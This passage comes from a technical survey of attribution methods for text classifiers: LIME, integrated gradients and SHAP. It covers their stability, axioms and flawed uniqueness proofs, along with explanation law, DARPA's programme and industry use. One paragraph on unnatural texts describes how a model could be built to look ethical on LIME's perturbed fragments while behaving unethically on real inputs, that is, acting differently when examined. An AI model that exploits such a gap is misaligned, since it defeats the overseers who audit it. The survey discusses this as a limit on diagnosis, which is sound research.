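The change in the second row is large, and it didn't require summarizing many pictures with a score like I_j. But the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. It also had no good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have undermined deserved trust too. In both this study and the newsgroup experiments, the fault appeared as a word or a patch of background that plainly had nothing to do with the task. People would probably find it harder to spot a fault spread across many ordinary-looking words.

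### Sampling noise

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text can produce different explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran it 100 times on individual newsgroup posts. For one post about cryptography, LIME consistently selected the same informative words, including "crypto". For other posts, the selected words could vary between runs or were uninformative. Zhang and colleagues count the uninformative words as a further source of uncertainty, but a classifier may actually depend on such words, as the classifier that used "Posting" did.

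Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured LIME's instability on BERT and two related models by varying the number of samples between 1,000 and 7,000. Average similarity to the explanations from the default 5,000 samples was 84 per cent for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82 per cent for tweets and 71.5 per cent for IMDB reviews, the longest texts. The explanations became more stable as the number of samples grew. An earlier study had used only 500 samples, which in their view greatly exaggerated the instability. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, found that some common similarity measures were so sensitive that they also overstated it.

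Drawing more samples answers this objection fairly well. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, which makes it useless as practical guidance. *S-LIME* (2021) instead uses a statistical procedure to decide when there are enough samples. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) offers two indices for checking whether repeated runs agree. Using only real training examples near the input also avoids random sampling, but *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that the fit may then be poor where such examples are scarce.

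Small changes to the text can also change the explanation, and the classifier may be the cause. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, added noise either to the word embeddings or to the output probabilities that LIME uses. On four text datasets, noise in the embeddings changed the ranking of words considerably, while noise in the probabilities barely affected it. They concluded that the models were the main source of the instability. If small changes to the input make a model's output change erratically, a faithful explanation should change too.

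### The choice of neighbourhood

More samples do not help with the choice of kernel. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's score for the word "came" in one document against the kernel's width. The score was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a sign change like the one for "good" in the invented example. The default width is 0.25, and they knew of no principled way to choose it. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, point out more generally that measuring faithfulness by accuracy near the input depends on how one defines "near" and how one samples there.

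Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME behaves sensibly on two kinds of model simple enough to analyse, though neither result covers neural networks. For small decision trees that check for particular words, LIME gives those words large coefficients and the rest small ones. For a linear model, when LIME's kernel is very wide, each word's score is approximately its exact attribution (its weight times its value in the text) multiplied by a constant of about 1.36.

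The user sees only LIME's scores and cannot tell which other inputs they apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin raised this problem themselves in *Anchors* (2018). They showed LIME explanations of an LSTM in which "not" had a positive influence in one sentence but not in another. A user who saw only the first explanation might well expect "not" to have a positive influence in the second sentence too. They proposed using anchors instead, which are rules with specific conditions under which they apply. For example, if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the model will almost always predict positive sentiment, whatever the other words are.

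In a study comparing LIME with anchors, 26 students predicted a model's answers on new cases or said that they didn't know. The four tasks involved tables of personal data and questions about images. After one LIME explanation, between 57.5 and 98.1 per cent of the students' predictions were correct, depending on the task. After one anchor, between 93.0 and 100 per cent were correct, although students made predictions less often than with LIME. On one task, students did slightly worse with LIME than with no explanation.

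### Unnatural texts

Most of LIME's samples are fragments made by randomly deleting words, such as "movie bad" or "This is" from "This movie is not bad". A classifier trained on whole sentences may treat these fragments very differently from real reviews.

For anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words instead of deleting them, choosing random substitutes with the same part of speech and a similar meaning. This keeps the sentence the same length and mostly coherent. They still listed realistic perturbations as an open problem for every method of this type. Madsen and colleagues describe replacing words with a mask token, which requires a model that can process masks.

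Madsen and colleagues report that a developer can exploit the difference between LIME's altered inputs, which are fragments, and real texts by building a model that appears ethical on the fragments and behaves unethically on ordinary inputs. They conclude that LIME can give a faithful explanation only if the model was trained without malicious intent. This condition is a problem for alignment diagnosis, since one of the things an examiner would want to find out is whether a model behaves differently when examined.

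## Integrated gradients and SHAP, 2017

In the invented sentiment model, deletion and gradient times input give "good" in "not good" a score of −1.0, while LIME with halving weights gives it 0. We cannot decide between these scores by experimenting on the model. In 2017 two groups started instead from axioms, properties that an attribution ought to have, and looked for a method that satisfies all of them. Sundararajan and colleagues, at Google, arrived at integrated gradients, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, at SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

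### Why axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for a way to test which attribution methods work. Image researchers had been altering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the model's output fell, but the output may fall only because the altered image resembles nothing in the training data. Others checked whether the high-scoring pixels lay inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. That check penalises a correct attribution whenever the model uses the background, as a network may do when it recognises a butterfly partly from the leaf underneath.

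Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could think of no test that would distinguish between a misbehaving attribution method, a misbehaving model and side effects of altering the data. If a heat map highlights an irrelevant word, the method may have misread the model, or the model may really use the word. A proof about a method holds for every model and dataset, so it can at least rule out some faults in the method.

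Lundberg and Lee instead wanted to clarify how the many existing attribution methods were related and when to prefer one to another. They noticed that six of these methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, explain a prediction with the same kind of formula, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They still had to determine which numbers to use.

### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

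Sundararajan and colleagues began with two axioms for methods that compare an input with a baseline. One, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Gradients fail this on the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose gradient is zero at x = 2.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. Gradients satisfy this requirement because they depend only on the function the network computes. Layer-wise relevance propagation does not, and neither does DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues had used to address saturation. DeepLIFT replaces each derivative inside the network with a ratio, the change in a unit's output between baseline and input divided by the change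 in what feeds that unit. These ratios can capture a change in output even when the input lies in a flat region, where the derivative is zero. But the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of successive functions, does not hold for these ratios, so the attributions depend on how the network divides the computation into steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks as an example:

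f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always give the same output, which is 1 at the input (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's ratios give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the reasoning process that led a model to its prediction, and two networks could reach identical outputs by different processes. An attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance must give both networks the same attributions, so it cannot show how their processes differ.

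### Adding up gradients along a path

The gradient at one point misses whatever happened on the way there. Integrated gradients therefore takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average slope with respect to input number i as α goes from 0 to 1. The score is this average multiplied by the total change in that number.

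For the saturated function, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients also gives credit to redundant words. When "awful" and "dreadful" each add 1 to x, each word scores 0.5, whereas deleting them one at a time gave both a score of zero.

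A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

With m = 20 this gives 0.9 for the saturated function, and with m = 100 it gives 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the integral. Integrated gradients also satisfies a third axiom, completeness, which means that the exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). A user can therefore check the approximation without knowing the true scores, because m is too small if the computed scores add up to something far from F(x) − F(x′).

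In a text model, each x_i is one number in one token's embedding. Adding up the scores of all the numbers in an embedding gives one signed score for the token, and the token scores have the same total as the scores of the individual numbers.

Completeness does not constrain how a method divides the total difference among the words. A method that assigned all of it to the first word of every text would also be complete.

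### What counts as no information

Every score from integrated gradients is relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the output being explained. They use a black image for image models and all-zero embeddings for text models. In a two-class sentiment model, a neutral text should have a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 0, so the advice to choose a baseline with near-zero output suits the logit better.

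The baseline matters even in a linear model, where integrated gradients scores each feature as its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. A baseline of zeros reproduces the exact attribution for the six-feature classifier, in which the absent exclamation mark scored 0. If the baseline is instead the average review, and a quarter of reviews contain an exclamation mark, the missing mark scores 2.0 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.5. Both scores are correct, the first relative to an empty text and the second relative to a typical review.

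The comparison also gives a score of zero to any input number that equals its baseline value. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the black pixels in a picture of a blackbird therefore get no credit when the baseline is black. They describe variants that average the scores over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a set of training examples.

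Text poses a further difficulty because an all-zero embedding belongs to no word, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. They justify using it by observing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. But the points between the baseline and the input belong to no word either, whereas the points between a black image and a photograph are darker versions of the photograph. At α = 0.3, a review consists of embeddings at 30 per cent of their normal length. Such inputs did not occur in training, yet the gradients there count as much as those near the real text.

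Discretized variants of integrated gradients replace the straight line with a path whose points lie at or near the embeddings of real words. They can keep completeness because the gradients along any reasonably smooth path add up to the same total, but a different path can divide that total differently among the words. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) also replaces the straight line, adapting the path to the model to reduce noise in the scores.

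### Trigger words and translations

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on two text models. One classified questions about data tables by the type of answer needed, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Older systems did this with hand-written rules that looked for trigger phrases, and the researchers wanted to see whether a trained network could supply new ones. The attributions mostly agreed with known rules, such as "how many" indicating a number, and suggested a new one, that "total number" does the same. They also showed that the network used a shortcut, treating "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?"

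For the other model, an LSTM-based translation system, integrated gradients attributed the probability of each German token to the English tokens, which shows roughly which words correspond. It attributed "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". This network was so nonlinear that the sum needed 100 to 1,000 points.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that the results for the translations made intuitive sense, which is evidence of plausibility. The "charles" finding is more interesting because nobody would have expected it, but the paper describes no follow-up, such as changing the name to see whether the predicted type changed. Outside text, the paper does trace one odd attribution to its cause. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which revealed a flaw in the architecture that prevented the network from telling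 such atoms apart.

### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting rise in earnings. Because that amount depends on who has already joined, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of joining.

In a text, the words are the members, and the earnings are the model's output v(S) when only the words in the set S remain. For a text whose n words form the set N, the score of word i is

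φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what word i adds to the words in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee state three properties for such scores. Local accuracy, which is the same property as completeness, means that the scores, plus a constant for the output with every word removed, add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a word adds at least as much in a new model as in the old one, whatever other words are present, its score must not fall. They argue that only the Shapley value has all three properties, and that methods that give other scores, including LIME, must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency.

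Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit according to Shapley values. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, they described a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. Participants divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1. Deletion would give each −3, because removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. In another story, three men jointly earned $1 for each question the best scorer among them answered correctly. They had 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, so the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

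People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to asking people is weaker here than usual, because the participants knew exactly how the score worked. The study is evidence about what people mean by a fair share in two small puzzles, not about whether they read a heat map over a film review as a set of fair shares.

### KernelSHAP

The formula requires the model's output for every subset of the words. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's best-known estimation method, fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of subsets, as LIME does. It differs from LIME in its weights and in requiring the linear model to match the original model's output exactly for the full text and for the text with every word removed.

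With M words, a subset that keeps s of them has the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of M. For a ten-word text, the weight is 0.1 for subsets that keep one word or nine, and 0.0014 for subsets that keep five. LIME's default kernel gives almost no weight to a text that has lost nine tenths of its words. KernelSHAP gives it the same weight as a text that has lost only a tenth, because what a word does on its own counts as much as what it does when nearly everything else is present.

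Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) set out the calculation in matrix form in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*. The formula for π gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty one, so they use a large number such as a million instead. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every subset. Otherwise, they sample subsets with larger weights more often, and the regression returns an approximation.

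Two words are few enough to do the fit by hand. In the "not good" model, the full phrase has a logit of −1.5 and the empty text has a logit of 0, so the two scores must add up to −1.5. Alone, "not" has a logit of −0.5 and "good" has a logit of 2. These add up to 1.5, which is 3 too high. The fit weights both words equally, so least squares subtracts 1.5 from each, giving −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good".

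### Removing a word

Calculating Shapley values requires the model's output for a text with words missing, but most models cannot leave an input blank. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given only the features in S. KernelSHAP estimates this by filling in the missing features with values from the training data and averaging the outputs. For classifiers that use word counts, Lundberg and Lee describe a simpler method that sets a removed word's count to zero. With neural text models, users commonly replace the word with a mask token or delete it.

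Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice of filling a "catch-22". If the filling doesn't depend on the remaining words, the model is run on texts unlike its training data, and its outputs for them affect the explanation of an ordinary text. If the filling does depend on them, it requires a second model of which words occur together, and a word can get credit even if the classifier ignores it. Suppose a classifier responds to "Los" and ignores "Angeles". The presence of "Angeles" makes "Los" much more likely, so the expected output changes and "Angeles" gets a non-zero score. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes the same trade-off and adds that realistic fillings take more computation.

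The scores also depend on what counts as one feature. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact duplicate of a feature changes the scores of the others, even though the model behaves the same on all real data. The same can happen with text. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains any complaint and 0 otherwise, and a review contains "awful" twice and "dreadful" once. If "awful" counts as one feature, as in LIME, each word gets a half. If each occurrence counts separately, each gets a third, so the score for "dreadful" falls from a half to a third.

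### Cost

For a sentence of 20 words, the methods need roughly this much computation:

| Method | Runs of the model |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Deleting one word at a time | 21 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass |
| LIME with default settings | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 |

The last figure is 2²⁰ and doubles with each additional word. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) puts the practical limit for most problems at 15 or 20 inputs, which a whole IMDB review far exceeds. KernelSHAP has no fixed number of runs, since the user decides how many subsets to draw. Filling the gaps from training data multiplies the number of runs by the number of fillings per subset.

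Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP's efficiency on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of its 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than averaging over random orders to reach the same accuracy. But on images of handwritten digits, they used 50,000 samples per explanation. Integrated gradients needs much less computation for long texts because the number of points on the line does not have to grow with the number of words.

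### "Not good" a third time

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on "not good". The model is F(a,b) = −0.5a + 2b − 3ab, and the baseline sets both dials to 0. Along the straight line the dials turn together, so a and b both average one half:

- "not": the slope is −0.5 − 3b, which averages −2.0
- "good": the slope is 2 − 3a, which averages +0.5

The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "not" comes first, it adds −0.5 and "good" then adds −1.0. If "good" comes first, it adds 2 and "not" then adds −3.5. The averages are again −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", which sum to the logit of −1.5.

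| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input; deletion | −3.5 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| LIME with halving weights | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Integrated gradients; Shapley value | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

So the sign of the score for "good" depends on the method. A heat map could show the word as evidence against the film, as irrelevant, or as evidence in its favour, and each would be a correct calculation from the same four outputs. The score of −1.0 measures the effect of "good" in this phrase, where deleting it raises the logit from −1.5 to −0.5. The score of +0.5 averages that effect with the effect of "good" when "not" is absent, so it doesn't mean that deleting "good" from this phrase would lower the logit.

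Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on −3ab partly by coincidence. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, when the baseline is zero, the Shapley value divides a product of powers equally among the inputs involved, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents. Both exponents in −3ab are 1, so both methods split the −3 equally.

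Replacing −3ab with −3ab⁵ leaves the logit unchanged for all four texts, because 0 and 1 are unchanged by taking the fifth power. The two models differ only at values between 0 and 1, which no text can produce. The Shapley values stay the same, but integrated gradients now assigns five sixths of the −3 to "good", so the scores become −1.0 for "not" and −0.5 for "good". Two models that agree on every possible text can thus get scores with opposite signs. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, since it applies only to models that also agree on inputs that are not texts.

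Sundararajan and colleagues give a shorter example in which the methods disagree. The function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller, so only changes in x₁ affect the output, and integrated gradients gives scores of 1 and 0. The Shapley value instead switches the numbers from baseline to input one at a time. The first switch leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each number gets 0.5 when the two possible orders are averaged. Integrated gradients' result is defensible because a slight increase in x₂ would not change the output, and the Shapley result is defensible because the output would be 0 without x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

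### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Each of the 2017 papers contains a theorem to the effect that only one method satisfies its axioms. Later authors found mistakes in both.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients in two steps. They first claimed that any method that satisfies implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy must integrate gradients along some path. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of the two models' scores, and dummy requires a score of zero for an input feature that never affects the output. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, which means that two input features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

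Sundararajan and colleagues took their first claim from a theorem about sharing the costs of a joint project. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that in cost sharing, greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A sentiment model breaks the first condition if adding "not" lowers its output. Without these conditions, methods using paths that double back can also satisfy the axioms, though the cost-sharing theorem excludes such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no attribution score may be negative if moving from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy all the axioms are then averages over paths that never double back.

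Those averages include both integrated gradients and the Shapley value. In the "not good" model, integrated gradients follows the diagonal across the square of dial settings, while the Shapley value averages the two routes along the edges, each of which turns one dial fully and then the other. Both methods satisfy the axioms described so far. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that the Shapley method also satisfies their axioms if averages over several paths are allowed. They objected to the amount of computation it needs and to its running the model on mixtures of input and baseline. The second objection seems weak for text, since a mixture with some words removed is at least closer to language than the row of shortened embeddings that integrated gradients uses.

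Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, disproved the claim that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry. Symmetry restricts the path only when the interchangeable inputs have equal values, so they constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. They called their example artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved a corrected version of the claim by also requiring that the scores stay the same when an input's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They found other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients too, but doubted that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

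SHAP's theorem has a similar gap. Lundberg and Lee started from a result in game theory that also assumes symmetry, and said they could drop this assumption because consistency implies it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample in which features are removed in one fixed order and each is credited with the change its removal causes. This method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but not symmetry, because two features that do exactly the same thing can get different scores. He also shows that the formula printed in the theorem does not always give scores with the right total, and proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry.

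For text, there is a reasonable alternative to symmetry. People read "not" before "good", so an attribution could add words in reading order, which would give −0.5 to "not" and −1.0 to "good". These scores also sum to −1.5 and satisfy all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar proposal for other kinds of data, which uses only orders in which causes come before their effects.

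### Which question the scores answer

The axioms determine a unique Shapley value only after someone has specified v(S), the output for every subset S of the words. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the various ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give such different results that the uniqueness theorem no longer justifies any of them. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature and the sign of a feature's score could differ for the same model depending on whether the explanation was of the probability, the logit or the final decision.

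Two other critiques, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. They prove that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. By this definition, "good" is irrelevant in "not good" because "not" makes the model's prediction negative whether or not "good" is there, yet the Shapley value of "good" for the logit is +0.5. The proofs are sound, but "refutation" is too strong a word, because they show that Shapley values don't identify which words guarantee the class, and the Shapley axioms don't require them to.

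The most serious objection to the axiomatic approach seems to be that the axioms don't address what a user might want to know. They require scores to add up, treat equivalent inputs equally and ignore irrelevant ones. They don't require scores to show whether the prediction would change without a certain word, or whether the model will respond to that word in the same way in the next review. Completeness can even prevent a method from answering the question about deletion. The effects of deleting "not" and "good" do not sum to the logit, so no complete method can report both. A later theorem extends this kind of limit to complete and linear methods in general.

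Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that the axioms rule out artefacts of the attribution method, but that their work had not addressed the interactions between input features or the logic a network uses.

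## Who wanted explanations and whether they helped, 2016–2022

The 2017 axioms do not depend on who will read an attribution or what that person needs to know. Lawmakers and funders had particular readers in mind, such as a person refused a loan by an algorithm or a soldier deciding whether to rely on an AI system. In companies, however, most users of attributions seem to have been the engineers who built the models.

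### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in 2018. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine-learning researchers that the law would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

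Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Articles 13 and 14 also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman reasoned that any adequate explanation would at least show how input features relate to predictions, so that someone could find out, for example, which features play the largest role or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. An attribution can show which features mattered for one applicant, but finding out whether minority applicants are treated differently requires looking at the whole model. Even in this early legal argument, then, explanations of individual predictions were not enough.

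Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in December 2016 that the GDPR contains no right to explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, and legislators had removed the right from the binding articles during drafting. Goodman and Flaxman had already noted that recitals are not law. Article 22 also covers only fully automated decisions, so it excludes many systems that advise a human. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected in 2017 that people harmed by a decision want action more than an explanation, and that outside auditors could learn a lot by testing a system's inputs and outputs.

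The Court of Justice of the European Union largely supported a right to explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that "meaningful information about the logic involved" includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Deletion measures this kind of change more directly than Shapley values do.

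Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems the right to ask about the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". An amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections, so people may be unable to use the right until those rules apply.

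Lenders in the United States already had a narrower duty to state the principal reasons for refusing credit, generally no more than four. They could take these reasons from the features with the largest attribution scores. Like most of the European cases, these credit decisions involve tables of personal data. The laws created demand for attribution in general, but much less for heat maps over text.

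### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched its explainable AI programme in 2016. Its aim, quoted in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), was to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. These end users were people who would work with such systems, including soldiers. The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that makes people trust a bad model more would defeat the purpose.

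*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes how DARPA's programme evaluated explanations. Explanations were supposed to improve users' mental models (their idea of how the system works) and their performance with the system, which would lead to appropriate trust. DARPA also wanted explanations to convey a system's strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. These aims concern the model as a whole, but much of the research the programme encouraged was about explaining single outputs.

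DARPA's emphasis on users has lasted. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, still treats calibrating users' trust as the primary goal. It counts regulators, domain experts and non-experts as end users but explicitly excludes AI developers.

### Software that spread the methods

Free software made attributions easy to compute. Lundberg's SHAP library offers KernelSHAP and faster methods for particular kinds of model, such as collections of decision trees. In 2019, Facebook released Captum for models built with PyTorch, a deep-learning framework. Captum includes integrated gradients and many other attribution methods, and developers can switch between them with little extra code.

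Two other tools were designed for language models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Irvine, released AllenNLP Interpret in 2019. It shows gradient-based heat maps in a web browser and can search for small changes to a text that alter the prediction. Google's Language Interpretability Tool, released in 2020, shows heat maps next to measures of accuracy on a whole dataset and lets the user edit a text to see how the output changes.

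People could also use these tools to look at many predictions at once. The SHAP library, for example, can plot scores from thousands of examples together. This works well for a table, where "income" means the same thing in every row, but less well for text.

### Who used explanations in companies

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so, from around 20 organisations, described how their organisations used explanations in practice. The paper lists eight of the uses they described:

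| What the model did | Kind of explanation | Who used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Assessed insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Flagged malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Supported cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Detected smiles in video | Feature attribution | Engineers |
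| Classified sentiment | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Supported access to Medicare | A similar input with a different output | Engineers |
| Detected objects in images | Small changes that fool the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

Engineers used the explanations in five of the eight cases, and domain experts used them in the other three. None of the explanations went directly to the people affected by the models' decisions. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that organisations mostly used local explanations to check models before deployment.

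Attribution is therefore not simply a toolkit for end users, though this depends partly on who counts as one. Bhatt and colleagues define an end user as anyone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which seems to include the loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Elsewhere they use the term for people affected by the model, whom the GDPR is meant to protect. The explanations reached end users in three of the eight cases under DARPA's meaning of the term, and in none under the GDPR's.

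The interviews are also a limited sample. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and the table lists only selected cases. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), a report on a workshop held with the Partnership, likewise found that explanations served developers rather than outsiders, but it cites the same interviews as evidence.

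Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to outsiders: some methods were too slow, some could reveal private training data, and the explanations often differed from what domain experts expected. Organisations usually treated the experts' judgement as the standard. At one company that served banks, risk analysts checked Shapley values to see whether a model used the features a person would use. The company thought less of LIME because its explanations did not match human intuition. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this tests plausibility, so it gives no reason to think the Shapley values were more faithful than LIME's explanations.

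The same company used integrated gradients to highlight for moderators the words that had led a model to flag a review as malicious. At another organisation, the quality-assurance team wanted to know how few word changes would flip a post's sentiment label. It ranked the words by their gradients, then changed the highest-ranked ones until the label flipped. The team did not need the gradients to explain the prediction faithfully, since it could check each change by running the model again.

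None of the interviewees had deployed a model-level method, although several wanted one. The company that served banks planned to average Shapley values over each predicted class to give risk analysts an overview. The organisation that detected smiles could examine the heat maps for one video but found no useful way to combine them over 100 million frames. Many of the data scientists without explanation tools wanted to find the kinds of input on which a model did badly, and those at financial companies had to submit whole models for audit. Practitioners had reasons to want model-level explanations well before anyone applied them to alignment, but they lacked a good way to build them from explanations of single predictions for images and text.

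### Predicting what a model will do

In LIME's user studies, explanations helped people choose the better of two classifiers. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output, which is a more direct test of how well they understand the model.

Hase and Bansal used a forward test and a counterfactual test. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers selected equal numbers of correct and incorrect model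 predictions so that students could not succeed by giving the true label.

The data came from 39 tests with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. Besides LIME and anchors, the study included prototype explanations, which showed a similar training example; decision boundary explanations, which showed edits that led to a different output; and a combination of all four.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy on film reviews, in points | Change on income records, in points |
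| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 |

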